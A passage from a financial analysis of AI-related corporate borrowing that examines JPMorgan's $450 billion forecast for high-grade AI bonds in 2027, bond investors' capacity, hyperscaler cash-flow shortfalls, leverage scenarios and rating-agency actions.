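The $450 billion therefore understates what the sector is committing to pay, probably by a lot, judging by recent filings. PIMCO found that hyperscalers' commitments on leases that had not yet begun rose from $675 billion at the end of February 2026 to $822 billion in later quarterly filings. That $147 billion increase exceeds the roughly $136 billion of bonds they had sold by then in 2026. Part of the rent is interest and is due far in the future, so the increase is worth less today, about $95 billion if the companies pay it evenly over 15 years and the interest rate is 6%. That is still a large addition to their bond sales.

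Amazon's total commitments grew even faster, rising 36%, or about $234 billion, in three months to reach $883 billion at the end of September 2026. That total includes bonds and the interest on them, as well as future leases and orders for equipment, so part of it overlaps with the borrowing JPMorgan counts.

Because of such overlaps, adding everything together would overstate the total. Meta's future rent for Hyperion and the vehicle's $27 billion of debt are largely the same money, since the rent repays the debt. Guarantees cost nothing unless something goes wrong. Lease commitments have built up over several years, while the $450 billion covers new borrowing in a single year.

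## Can bond investors absorb $450 billion in a year?

Investors can probably absorb $450 billion of high-grade AI bonds in 2027, but they will likely demand higher yields, especially on long bonds from companies that borrow repeatedly. By October 26, 2026, companies had sold about $1.76 trillion of US high-grade bonds that year, narrowly beating the full-year record from 2020 (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record*). JPMorgan's forecast is about a quarter of that amount, though companies can sell some of the AI bonds in other currencies.

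AI's share of new high-grade bonds rose from 1% in 2024 to 7% in 2025 and 18% in 2026 up to early August, according to Zach Ablon, who heads the credit sales desk at Goldman Sachs.

### What limits demand

Many pension funds and insurers cap their holdings of any one company's debt at 2% or 3% of assets, Karen Choi of the fund manager Capital Group said in CTV News' *US corporate AI debt surge tests investor limits as fatigue emerges* (2026). A fund with $10 billion and a 2% cap can own up to $200 million of Amazon's bonds. If it already has $170 million, it can buy only $30 million more, however high the yield.

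Caps on holdings of a single issuer's bonds don't capture all of a fund's exposure to AI. A fund that owns Oracle's bonds and bonds repaid from rent that Oracle pays depends on Oracle for both. Some of Goldman's clients also say they already own a lot of technology shares, which makes them less keen to add technology debt.

Index weights work in the opposite direction, because a bond index gives the most weight to the companies with the most debt. Suppose a $100 billion index fund receives no new money while the hyperscalers' weight rises from 5% to 6%. It must buy $1 billion of their bonds and sell $1 billion of everyone else's. In *AI boom highlights a flawed bond market*, Versey (2026), the chief executive of Aviva Investors, warns of a loop in which more borrowing raises a company's weight and forces index funds to buy more of its bonds. He thinks this keeps yields too low to discourage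 borrowing, as it did for US shale companies in the last decade. Aviva sells actively managed funds, which compete with index funds. Hyperscalers' spreads also widened in 2026 despite the loop.

Hyperscalers still made up only about 5% of the US high-grade market in September, double their share two years earlier, according to 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元* (2026). The share is much larger under broader definitions. Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* (2026) puts the whole technology sector at about 10% of one main index. JPMorgan put AI and data center companies at 14.5% of its own index and expected them to pass 20% by 2030, according to City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* (2026).

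Demand for long bonds may run out before demand for shorter ones. Life insurers and pension funds owe money decades from now, so they like bonds that last as long. Such bonds used to be scarce, but by August 2026 AI companies had sold 40% of the year's new high-grade bonds with maturities of 15 years or more. The hyperscalers accounted for only about 4% of all high-grade debt but a third of new bonds lasting at least 30 years, according to BNY's *Hyperscaler credit*.

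In early 2026, about 15 insurers would each order at least $50 million of the 30-year bonds in each of the larger AI deals. By the end of the second quarter, the number of insurers placing orders that large had roughly halved. Ablon pointed out that Amazon was selling books online 30 years ago, so lending to a technology company for 30 years involves a lot of uncertainty.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management says demand for long corporate bonds is narrower in the US than in Europe, where pension funds need more of them. Alphabet sold £1 billion of 100-year bonds in the UK in February and received orders for nearly ten times that amount.

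These buyers can also avoid the risk of a company defaulting by buying government debt. The 10-year US Treasury yield was 5% on October 26, so an investor could earn a fairly high return without taking any risk on AI.

### What wider spreads cost

An extra 15 basis points on $450 billion of bonds would cost the borrowers $675 million a year. At the 5.4% that high-grade bonds yielded in August, the yearly interest would be about $24 billion, so the extra 15 basis points would add less than 3%. Even an extra 60 basis points, roughly the increase that analysts saw on Amazon's long bonds within a year, would cost $2.7 billion a year, or 0.2% of JPMorgan's forecast for AI capital spending in 2027.

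Higher spreads are therefore unlikely to make hyperscalers borrow much less. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* compares their borrowing costs of 5.5% to 7% with a 20-year average return on invested capital of 17.75% and concludes that they are not sensitive to price. Most of that return came from businesses other than AI data centers, so new projects could earn far less. But a company that expects a return close to 17.75% won't cancel a data center because borrowing costs rise by 0.15 percentage points.

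The same change matters much more to investors who already own the bonds. If the spread on a 30-year bond paying 6% widens by 15 basis points, the bond's price falls by about 2.1%. An investor who owns $100 million of the bond loses $2.1 million, which is 14 times the extra $150,000 a year that someone buying the same amount of new bonds would earn.

Bond buyers have a reason to wait if they expect the same company to offer more bonds soon on better terms. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), Invesco's head of North American high-grade credit said the firm was keeping cash in reserve to buy AI bonds when they became cheaper. Amanda Lynam of Goldman Sachs thinks companies could reassure investors by promising not to borrow again for several quarters.

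### How banks estimate the room left

One method starts from how much debt the companies can carry. Analysts choose a ratio of debt to yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) that still suits a high-grade company, then calculate how much more each company could borrow before reaching it. For example, a company with $100 billion of EBITDA and $60 billion of debt has a ratio of 0.6. At a ratio of 3, it would owe $300 billion, so it could borrow $240 billion more.

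Goldman's analysts estimated that the companies had room to borrow about $2 trillion if debt were limited to three times EBITDA, or two times after subtracting cash. The companies had this much room because they started with so little debt. M&G's *Tech issues* expected some of them to have debt of 0.4 to 0.7 times EBITDA even after heavy borrowing, compared with an average of just under 3 times for US high-grade companies.

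That method measures how much debt the companies could support, not how much investors want to own. To estimate investor demand, Goldman compared the hyperscalers with the three largest borrowers in the market, all US banks. None has more than $175 billion of debt in the main index or makes up more than 2.3% of it. Bringing the hyperscalers up to the banks' level would add $510 billion of debt. Lynam said some clients think even this estimate is too high, because they own fewer bank shares than technology shares and because AI companies sell so many long bonds.

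*Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (ANI, 2026) reported JPMorgan's August 2026 estimate that hyperscalers could sell another $1.7 trillion of high-grade debt before investors grow more worried about concentration. The bank noted that the market was far less concentrated than in earlier credit cycles and that insurers still had room to buy. News coverage doesn't give the limit the bank used for each company, but we can estimate what $1.7 trillion implies.

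If $175 billion is 2.3% of the index, the index contains about $7.6 trillion of bonds. Five hyperscalers with $175 billion each would have $875 billion in total, so Goldman's figure implies they now have about $365 billion, or 5% of the index. The table assumes that the rest of the market stays the same size and that each company can reach the same share.

| Average share per hyperscaler | Combined share | Additional debt |
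|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | $440 billion |
| 3% | 15% | $910 billion |
| 4.4% | 22% | $1.7 trillion |

JPMorgan's estimate would take the average hyperscaler well past the 2% to 3% caps that Choi described. The estimate can still be right if other investors have looser limits, the rest of the market grows, or companies sell many of the bonds abroad. J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects hyperscalers to approach 10% of the US high-grade market by 2030, or about 2% each, which is within typical caps.

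All these totals overstate how much the companies can borrow, because one company can't use another's unused limit. Microsoft had sold no bonds in 2026 by the end of November, but any demand for its debt doesn't help Amazon, which had sold about $99 billion of bonds, including those in foreign currencies.

### Signs of strain in 2026

Investors became harder to please over the summer. The table compares measures from J.P. Morgan Asset Management, Goldman Sachs and CTV News. A new-issue concession is the extra yield a new bond offers over the same company's existing bonds.

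| Measure | Before | By August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for each $1 of hyperscaler bonds | $3.50 to $4.50 | $1.40 on one unexpected sale |
| New-issue concession | 2 to 3 basis points | Up to 20 basis points |
| Spread on Goldman's group of leading AI companies | 74 basis points | Nearly twice that |
| Spread on Amazon's new long bonds | About 60 basis points | About 120 basis points |

Some hyperscalers' spreads widened by 15 basis points after heavy borrowing in June and July, but JPMorgan's analysts found that part of this had reversed by early August. 金融界 reported that the analysts also noted that SpaceX and Amazon bonds traded poorly after their sale, and took this as a sign that investors were less willing to buy more bonds. The analysts thought investors were worried about the amount and timing of new debt rather than whether the companies would repay it.

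Oracle is a partial exception, because its credit rating fell too. In October, insuring its debt against default for five years cost about 300 basis points a year, or $3 million for every $100 million of bonds. The price for CoreWeave passed 1,100 basis points. Ehsan found that insurance on Amazon, Alphabet and Meta debt also reached record prices. The strain had therefore spread to some of the strongest borrowers.

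AI companies issued $23 billion of debt worldwide in September, down from $113 billion in June, according to Financial Times figures in *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026). The fall looks worrying because September is normally a busy month for bond sales. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Record supply meets disciplined buyers* suggests that some companies had hurried to borrow in August to avoid the September rush, which would explain part of the fall.

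Banks were also becoming more careful about how much AI risk they held. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that the bank was tightening credit, and about $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data center campus became stressed. This can affect the bond market later, because fewer construction loans in 2026 could mean fewer finished projects for bonds to refinance.

Despite the pullback, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley were arranging about $43.5 billion of debt in October for a vehicle that will lease Broadcom equipment to Anthropic. Banks can sell much of this kind of debt to investors, so they may still be willing to arrange deals that they wouldn't keep on their own books.

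New borrowers had to accept worse terms. The most expensive part of SpaceX's planned $40 billion chip financing could cost up to 8.75%, compared with 6.65% on its most expensive bonds from June. Investors in the newer deal rely on leased chips, so the two aren't equivalent, but a difference of 2.1 percentage points is large.

### Investors were still buying in November

Alphabet offered €6 billion of bonds at the start of November and drew more than €17 billion of orders, according to Kitson (2026), in *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow*. That is about €2.80 of orders for every euro on offer, much better than the weak sale in the summer. Ten days later, Alphabet's first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars attracted about $5 billion of early orders, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). (The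 title gives the amount in Singapore dollars.) Some of those orders came from the banks arranging the sale, so the total overstates outside demand.

*Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Meta's first euro bond drew a record order book, yet the company paid 1.4 times what Alphabet did. Investors had plenty of money for AI but chose carefully among borrowers.

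These sales are weaker evidence about the dollar market, which would probably have to absorb most of the $450 billion. PIMCO's *The AI Split Between US Dollar and Euro Investment Grade* (2026) finds more investor fatigue in the dollar market than in the euro market. J.P. Morgan Asset Management calls borrowing abroad sensible, but also a tacit admission that dollar investors can't comfortably absorb all the debt.

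The US market as a whole provides better evidence. At the end of November, Brill put high-grade spreads in the high 70s in basis points, slightly below the roughly 80 implied by Choi's August figures. Yields were near the 80th percentile for the past decade, which attracts insurers and other buyers who care more about total income than the spread. If AI borrowing had exhausted investors' demand for bonds, we would expect spreads on ordinary companies to have widened too, and they hadn't.

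Brill manages funds that may own these bonds and so has an interest in a calm market. But other investors report the same spreads, which are easy to check.

### Did JPMorgan change its mind about capacity?

In August, JPMorgan wrote that wider spreads were "not a reflection of insurers already hitting issuer risk limits". In November, according to 中财网, its strategists wrote that debt markets were nearing the limit of their capacity. New borrowing can't explain the change, because even $100 billion of hyperscaler bond sales between the two notes, which is more than Brill's totals suggest, would have used only 6% of the $1.7 trillion.

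The two statements can both be true. The August estimate is the total that investors could eventually own, with no deadline, while the November statement accompanies a forecast of yearly borrowing. Investors might be willing to own another $1.7 trillion of hyperscaler bonds by 2032 but still struggle to buy $600 billion of AI debt in one year, because they need time to raise money and receive payments from older bonds.

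The November statement also covers more markets. High-yield funds, banks and private lenders have their own limits, and several of them had pulled back by October. Bank loans could be scarce while bond investors still have plenty of room to buy Alphabet's bonds.

This reading also fits the 22% rise in high-grade borrowing that the strategists expect in 2027. Still, within three months they went from emphasizing how much room remained to emphasizing how little, and they now expect companies to rely more on their own cash. They probably became more cautious, even if the two notes don't contradict each other.

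### Why J.P. Morgan Asset Management's number is so much lower

J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects hyperscalers to sell $220 to $300 billion of bonds in 2027. That is $150 to $230 billion less than the strategists' forecast, largely because it covers only five companies. The strategists' $450 billion covers high-grade bonds for AI in general, which should include bonds from companies such as Nvidia and from high-grade data center projects.

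Figures for 2026 give an idea of how much the other borrowers contribute. Brill counted about $229 billion of bonds sold by the hyperscalers by the end of November. Subtracting this from the strategists' $368 billion leaves about $139 billion for everyone else. Using J.P. Morgan Asset Management's forecast of $279 billion for 2026 instead leaves $89 billion.

If the other borrowers raise as much in 2027 as they did in 2026, they will account for 59% to 93% of the gap at the top of the asset manager's range, and 39% to 60% at the bottom. At the top, growth in project bonds could account for the rest. At the bottom, other borrowers would have to raise $230 billion, well above either estimate for 2026, so the strategists and the asset manager probably also disagree about how much the hyperscalers will borrow.

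Goldman's forecasts for 2027 are higher, and the bank has more than one:

| Forecast for 2027 | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan Asset Management, August | Bonds from five hyperscalers | $220 to $300 billion |
| Goldman Sachs trader, September | Senior debt from hyperscalers and chip companies | About $340 billion |
| Goldman Sachs data, September | All new hyperscaler debt | $420 billion |
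| JPMorgan strategists, November | Public high-grade bonds for AI | $450 billion |

The trader is Jeffrey Papai, whose scenario appears in Tiarsmith's *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (2026). The $420 billion comes from BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). It is 35% of the $1.2 trillion that Goldman expects hyperscalers to spend, the share that Lynam expected them to fund with debt in 2027. If Goldman is right and most of that debt is high-grade bonds, JPMorgan's $450 billion leaves very little for other AI borrowers and is probably too low.

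### Other borrowers and long-term interest rates

So far, many companies with no connection to AI have found it easier to borrow. Loren Moran of Wellington Management told BNN Bloomberg that recent bonds to fund pharmaceutical and insurance takeovers needed little or no concession, because investors wanted something other than hyperscaler debt. John Queen, a fund manager at Capital Group, said in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market* that he had seen bonds from hyperscaler-type companies rated A or AA trade at yields typical of BBB or even BB.

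That advantage may not last. Neil Sutherland of the fund manager Schroders noted that as technology spreads widen, other bonds look expensive by comparison. Investors could then sell those bonds to buy AI debt, which would widen other companies' spreads too. City AM reports that regulatory changes are expected to reduce banks' need to borrow, which may leave investors with more money for AI debt.

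Every company also pays the Treasury yield plus its own spread, so AI borrowing can raise other companies' borrowing costs by pushing up Treasury yields. Suppose a drug company's spread falls by 5 basis points because investors who want to avoid AI buy its bonds, while the Treasury yield rises by 10. The company then pays 5 basis points more to borrow.

Michael Cembalest, a strategist at JPMorgan, has compared AI borrowing with the government's. By early September 2026, the five hyperscalers and Nvidia had issued about $320 billion of debt, including debt from vehicles whose leases the companies back. Cembalest converted the long-term part into 10-year equivalents, the amount of 10-year bonds that would be equally sensitive to interest rates. At a yield of 5.5%, for example, $100 million of 30-year bonds counts as about $190 million. He got $303 billion, or 68% of the Treasury's new long-term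 borrowing that year, which implies the Treasury borrowed about $446 billion.

The 68% compares AI companies' borrowing with the government's, which matters because the two compete for some of the same buyers. It doesn't measure the share of the government's available funding that AI companies took, or how far they raised its interest rate. Hyperscalers have few old bonds coming due, so investors can't simply reinvest repayments from the same companies, as they often do with banks. Most of the money for new hyperscaler bonds has to be new or come from selling other assets.

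The effect of hyperscaler borrowing on Treasury yields is hard to isolate. In August, the 30-year yield reached its highest level since 2007, and demand at some Treasury auctions had weakened. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* concludes that hyperscaler borrowing may have modestly reduced demand. Inflation and expected interest rate increases were pushing yields up at the same time. The 10-year yield fell from 5.31% to 5% between October 5 and October 26, even as total high-grade bond sales approached their record.

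AI borrowing may also affect Treasuries less as it becomes riskier. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) explains that AI bonds compete most directly with Treasuries when they are almost as safe and pay only slightly more. As spreads widen, AI bonds start to attract buyers who would otherwise own ordinary corporate debt, so AI borrowers would compete more with other companies and less with the Treasury.

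## How much must companies pay from their own cash, and can they afford it?

JPMorgan's strategists expect the AI industry to need $2.9 trillion of equity funding over five years, or $580 billion a year, mostly from companies' own cash flow. The hyperscalers can probably afford this, but they plan to spend more than they earn for at least two years, so they will also have to borrow. Whether they can repay the debt comfortably will depend on how fast AI revenue grows.

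The press accounts don't split the $2.9 trillion between cash flow and new shares. In June the strategists expected $400 billion from new shares, 金融界 reported. If that figure hasn't changed, companies must supply the other $2.5 trillion from cash flow, or $500 billion a year, two and a half times as much as in the June forecast.

A company doesn't have to repay money it raises by selling shares, but its existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of it. The five companies usually counted as hyperscalers raised $255 billion from new shares and bonds by early June 2026, more than twice what they raised in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). By the end of August, those five and SpaceX had raised over $400 billion, 央广网 reported. Neither total separates shares from bonds.

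### What $580 billion a year would take from cash flow

In June, JPMorgan expected the hyperscalers' operating cash flow to pass $900 billion by 2027. If they paid the whole $580 billion themselves, they would use 64% of that cash flow. This assumption is cautious because other companies will provide some of the money.

The remaining $320 billion would have to cover dividends, share buybacks (a company's purchases of its own shares) and capital spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The table uses the rough estimate of $220 billion for non-AI capital spending from the comparison of forecasts for 2026. It also uses JPMorgan's June forecast that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed $1.1 trillion in 2027.

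| Hyperscalers in 2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $900 billion |
| Own cash spent on AI | $580 billion |
| Other capital spending | $220 billion |
| Cash left for shareholders and savings | $100 billion |
| Total capital spending | $1,100 billion |
| Capital spending that their own cash does not cover | $300 billion |

On these numbers, the hyperscalers would have to raise $300 billion in outside funding, which is the top of J.P. Morgan Asset Management's range for their bond sales in 2027. Because the inputs are rough, the match is only weak evidence that JPMorgan's equity forecast and its cash flow forecast are compatible.

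Paying the $2.9 trillion doesn't require fast growth in cash flow. If the hyperscalers' operating cash flow stayed at $900 billion a year through 2031, they would generate $4.5 trillion over the five years. If it grew by 20% a year, it would reach about $1.9 trillion in 2031, and $580 billion, a fifth of the $2.9 trillion, would be only 31% of that.

### How large is the shortfall?

Hyperscalers already invest more than their cash flow covers. Moody's expects five of them and CoreWeave to invest $800 billion in 2026, but their cash flow after dividends was only $644 billion in the year to June, according to 界面新闻's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026). The $156 billion difference probably overstates the shortfall for 2026, because the spending figure runs to December while the cash flow figure stops in June, and the companies' earnings have been growing.

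Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion in the year to September, 央广网 reported. Analysts generally expect the company to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, up from the $220 billion it plans for 2026. Its operating cash flow would have to grow by $80 billion to keep this shortfall from widening. Amazon sold about $99 billion of bonds in the first 11 months of 2026, more than twice the shortfall, so it is probably raising some of the money for 2027 in advance.

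Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. JPMorgan's June figures imply the same low point. S&P Global Ratings expects each of the six companies it counts as hyperscalers, including SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

S&P's forecast therefore includes Microsoft, which had sold no bonds in 2026 by the end of November. In August, JPMorgan's analysts called Microsoft the biggest unknown in the market because a bond sale would be its first since 2017, 金融界 reported. Microsoft could cover a shortfall from savings for a while, but if it starts to borrow, hyperscaler bond sales could rise even without more borrowing by the other companies.

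If the shortfall shrinks evenly from $200 billion in 2027 to zero in 2029, the hyperscalers will need about $300 billion in outside funding over 2027 and 2028, not counting payments to shareholders. JPMorgan's forecast implies that the whole industry will borrow about $1.6 trillion in two average years. Other companies, such as the developers that build data centers and lease them to hyperscalers, must therefore account for most of the borrowing. An estimate based only on the hyperscalers' free cash flow leaves out this debt, even though their spending plans support it.

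Brill and S&P both expect slower growth in capital spending to help free cash flow recover. If companies keep increasing their budgets as quickly as they did in 2026, free cash flow will probably stay negative for longer.

### Debt has grown about as fast as earnings

Brill argues that the rise in debt looks less worrying next to the rise in earnings. Since the end of 2024, hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion and their yearly EBITDA by $323 billion. They have added $1.13 of debt for every extra dollar of yearly EBITDA, while the average US high-grade company owes just under $3 for every dollar of its yearly EBITDA. Brill also cites a projection that hyperscalers' EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029.

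A hypothetical company shows how much depends on that growth. In 2026 it has $150 billion of EBITDA and $105 billion of debt, so its leverage ratio is 105 ÷ 150, or 0.7. It then borrows another $75 billion every year.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | $105 billion | $180 billion | $255 billion | $330 billion |
| Leverage if EBITDA grows 30% a year | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
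| Leverage if EBITDA grows 10% a year | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Leverage if EBITDA does not grow | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The company's debt more than triples, but its leverage barely rises if earnings grow as fast as projected. Even if earnings don't grow, leverage stays below the high-grade average. EBITDA would have to fall by 27%, to $110 billion, for leverage to reach 3 in 2029.

Confident statements about how much more hyperscalers can borrow are based on calculations like this. In September, Stephanie Aliaga of J.P. Morgan Asset Management thought six of them could comfortably add about $1.5 trillion of debt, according to 金融界. Moody's put the adjusted debt of the five largest at about $770 billion in mid-2026, so adding that much would roughly triple it.

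However, EBITDA makes companies that own a lot of AI chips look more profitable than they are, because it leaves out the value the chips lose each year. Suppose a company buys chips for $100 million, rents them out for $40 million a year and spends $10 million a year on power and staff. Its EBITDA is $30 million a year. If the chips last five years, they lose $20 million of value a year, which leaves a profit of $10 million before interest and tax. If they last only three years, they lose $33 million a year and the company makes a loss, but its EBITDA is still $30 million.

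The ratio also depends on what an analyst counts as debt. Moody's found another $2.8 trillion of commitments, mostly outside its debt calculation, including about $1 trillion of data center leases that had not yet begun. The next table compares three totals with the $644 billion of yearly cash flow after dividends. (That cash flow includes CoreWeave's, while the debt figures do not include its debt, but CoreWeave is small enough for this to make little difference.)

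| What counts as debt | Total | Multiple of yearly cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's adjusted debt | $770 billion | 1.2 |
| Adjusted debt and leases not yet begun | $1.4 trillion | 2.2 |
| Adjusted debt and all other commitments | $3.6 trillion | 5.5 |

The middle row values the leases at $650 billion, the present value of $1 trillion of rent paid evenly over 15 years at a 6% interest rate. This is probably the fairest of the three measures. The last row overstates the burden because its $2.8 trillion includes payments far in the future and orders for equipment that will earn revenue. By the middle measure, the companies still look healthy, though their debt is nearly twice as high as by the first.

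Rent also reduces the cash companies have available. Spread over 15 years, $1 trillion of leases would cost $67 billion a year, or 7% of the operating cash flow that JPMorgan expects in 2027. As these leases begin, hyperscalers' cash flow will fall unless the new data centers earn enough to cover the rent.

### What the rating agencies did

In July 2026, S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade level, because of its AI spending and "an uncertain path to profitability", according to *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* (Jones, 2026). One more cut by S&P would lower the rating to junk, and some of Oracle's current lenders might then have to sell its debt.

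On October 30, S&P left Meta's rating unchanged but lowered its outlook from stable to negative, a warning of a possible downgrade. 央广网 reported that S&P expected Meta's capital spending to stay high and its free cash flow to remain negative, and saw limited ability for the company to make money from AI.

S&P also found that leverage at companies such as Amazon and Meta was close to the level at which it would lower their ratings. But S&P sets stricter limits for companies with high ratings, and these two are rated AA or AA- because their main businesses earn large, predictable profits. A company rated AA- is seven steps above junk, while Oracle is one step above it. A downgrade would probably raise Meta's borrowing costs somewhat without forcing investors to sell its bonds.

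Rating agencies may not see all of the companies' obligations. Mark Habib, S&P's global head for digital infrastructure, told reporters on October 19 that there was probably "more (debt) out there that we are not seeing", but he gave no estimate of the amount. In some deals, a hyperscaler effectively guarantees a data center or a smaller AI company. S&P may not know about the guarantee if the hyperscaler doesn't disclose it and S&P doesn't rate the deal.

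Suppliers and developers can borrow against a hyperscaler's promises before the hyperscaler records any liability, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). These promises are most likely to become expensive when demand for AI is weak, which is also when the hyperscaler would earn less from its own data centers. Adding the average expected cost of the promises to the hyperscaler's debt would therefore understate its risk.

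Habib saw no need to change any ratings at that point, because S&P rates companies over the long term. According to Jones, Habib said this could change if spending became unsustainable, either because companies invested even more or because competition for revenue grew too intense. At the time, S&P expected its six hyperscalers to spend more than $7 trillion from 2025 to 2030. By December 4, it had raised that estimate to more than $8 trillion, including over $1.4 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026). S&P's own estimates therefore show one of Habib's two warning signs, an increase in planned investment, which makes further negative outlooks in 2027 more likely.

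Moody's judged in a November 30 report that most hyperscalers could handle more debt, but it expected more risk to pass to banks, private credit funds and other investors in data centers, according to the Thai news site RYT9. Moody's expects leverage to rise if cash flow keeps lagging behind investment, and higher borrowing costs could then slow spending at companies with less financial room.

JPMorgan's figures support that concern. In October the bank estimated that neoclouds would generate about $30 billion of operating cash flow in 2026 and spend about $80 billion on capital investment and research, according to 许 in *摩根大通：新云厂商融资承压难撼AI基建周期，科技板块今年仍有4000亿美元盈余*. That spending is about 2.7 times their operating cash flow, compared with about 1.2 times for the hyperscalers in 2027. JPMorgan thought hyperscalers could take over the neoclouds' construction if necessary, which might keep the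 buildout going but wouldn't necessarily repay the neoclouds' lenders.

Interest rates add to the pressure on these weaker borrowers. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, thinks AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if rates stay at or above their current level for more than a quarter or two, 央广网 reported. The hyperscalers are less exposed because much of their debt is at rates fixed for many years.

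### What could companies cut first?

A company short of cash would probably stop buying back shares first, because it hasn't promised to continue. Dividends are harder to cut because shareholders rely on them and would see a cut as a sign of trouble.

JPMorgan's October report presents buybacks as a large safety margin. It estimated that the world's listed technology companies would generate $2.2 trillion of operating cash flow in 2026 and spend $1.8 trillion on capital investment and research, 许 reported. That leaves a surplus of $400 billion, and the bank concluded that the sector borrows mainly because it keeps buying back shares. (Operating cash flow normally excludes money already spent on research, so JPMorgan must have added that money back. Otherwise it counted the cost twice and the true surplus is larger.)

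The surplus belongs to chipmakers such as Nvidia, which earn far more than they invest, while the hyperscalers and neoclouds that buy the chips need the cash. Nvidia's cash helps a neocloud build a data center only if Nvidia lends to it, invests in it or guarantees its debts. JPMorgan suggests that chipmakers could support neoclouds this way, but that would leave the chipmakers even more exposed to a fall in demand for AI.

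Hyperscalers would still have a $200 billion shortfall in free cash flow in 2027 if they stopped all buybacks and dividends, because free cash flow is calculated before those payments. In the table for 2027, stopping both would save up to $100 billion and reduce the outside funding they need from $300 billion to $200 billion. To avoid raising that $200 billion, they would have to cut capital spending by 18% or use savings.

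JPMorgan also tested a case in which technology companies' capital spending grows by 25% a year through 2030 and their cash flow by 20%. It found a small surplus in 2030. Applying those rates to the whole $1.8 trillion gives a surplus of about $170 billion that year, and one more year at the same rates would eliminate it.

The bank's credit strategists expect AI capital spending to grow much faster at first, rising by about $700 billion in 2027. If cash flow grew by 20% that year, the surplus would shrink from $400 billion to about $140 billion. The technology sector as a whole could still pay for its investments, but it would have much less left for buybacks.

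Cutting new projects would save the most. A company can drop a site before it signs a lease or orders equipment, but it still owes rent on leases it has already signed. If a company decided in early 2027 to build less, its spending would therefore fall mainly in 2028 and later.

### Repayment depends on AI revenue

The Chinese investment bank CICC estimated in July that AI applications would eventually need about $1 trillion of revenue a year to repay debt and earn a 10% return on the money invested, 金融界 reported. To reach that level by 2030, revenue would have to nearly double every year for five years. Large cloud companies' capital spending rose from about 12% of their revenue in 2023 to 23% in 2025, and analysts' forecasts imply more than 40% in 2027.

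Profit margins and the life of the equipment matter more than revenue alone. CICC found that investors could earn a positive return if the EBITDA margin was about 50% and the equipment lasted about five years. If the margin was below 20%, even long-lasting equipment wouldn't earn enough to cover the cost of capital. On $1 trillion of annual revenue, EBITDA would be $500 billion at a 50% margin and $200 billion at 20%.

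The buildout JPMorgan forecasts would probably need more revenue than that. At Lee and Greenbaum's unit costs, and with chips that last five years, 151 GW of finished data centers would lose about $940 billion of value a year. Covering that loss at a 50% margin would take about $1.9 trillion of annual revenue, before any return to investors.

The strategists' 2025 estimate was far lower, at $650 billion of yearly revenue for a 10% return on roughly $5 trillion. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion, which leaves only $150 billion a year for running costs and replacing worn-out chips. The estimate makes sense only as a yield before the cost of replacing equipment, so it is a poor guide to what AI companies must earn in the long run.

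The requirement may be below $1.9 trillion. Hyperscalers use some of their computing power for their own advertising and search, where it can earn back its cost without anyone buying an AI product. Chips may also last longer than five years or become cheaper to replace. But these factors would have to cut the requirement nearly in half to match CICC's figure.

Estimates of current revenue are even less certain. JPMorgan's October report cites a survey suggesting that large companies could spend up to $1.5 trillion on AI worldwide in 2026. The survey very probably counts much more than spending on AI applications, so it doesn't show that the investments are paying off, even though its upper figure is well above CICC's revenue target.

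Companies have time to repay their bonds. CICC expects only about $28 billion of large cloud companies' bonds to come due each year from 2027 to 2032, about 3% of the operating cash flow that JPMorgan expects in 2027. Many of their bonds last 10 to 30 years. However, chips with a five-year life will need replacing 25 years before a 30-year bond issued to buy them comes due. CICC warns that refinancing gives companies more time but can't replace cash flow, because a company that keeps borrowing against disappointing projects ends up with more debt and higher interest costs.

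This repayment is less secure because OpenAI and Anthropic are large customers of the companies that invest in them. 央广网 reported that Amazon put billions of dollars into Anthropic, which agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. That spending and the lease payments on Anthropic's Google chips, roughly $8 billion a year, average at least $18 billion a year in total, or 38% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026. The share will fall if Anthropic keeps growing quickly, but the company will still owe the payments if its growth stalls.

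Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI and is its largest cloud provider. If OpenAI could not pay its bills, Microsoft would lose revenue and its stake would be worth less. Nvidia might also have to honor its guarantee of OpenAI's lease in Ohio. Tobias Adrian, a special adviser at the International Monetary Fund, warned that damage to one AI company's profits could spread quickly to the others because they invest in one another.

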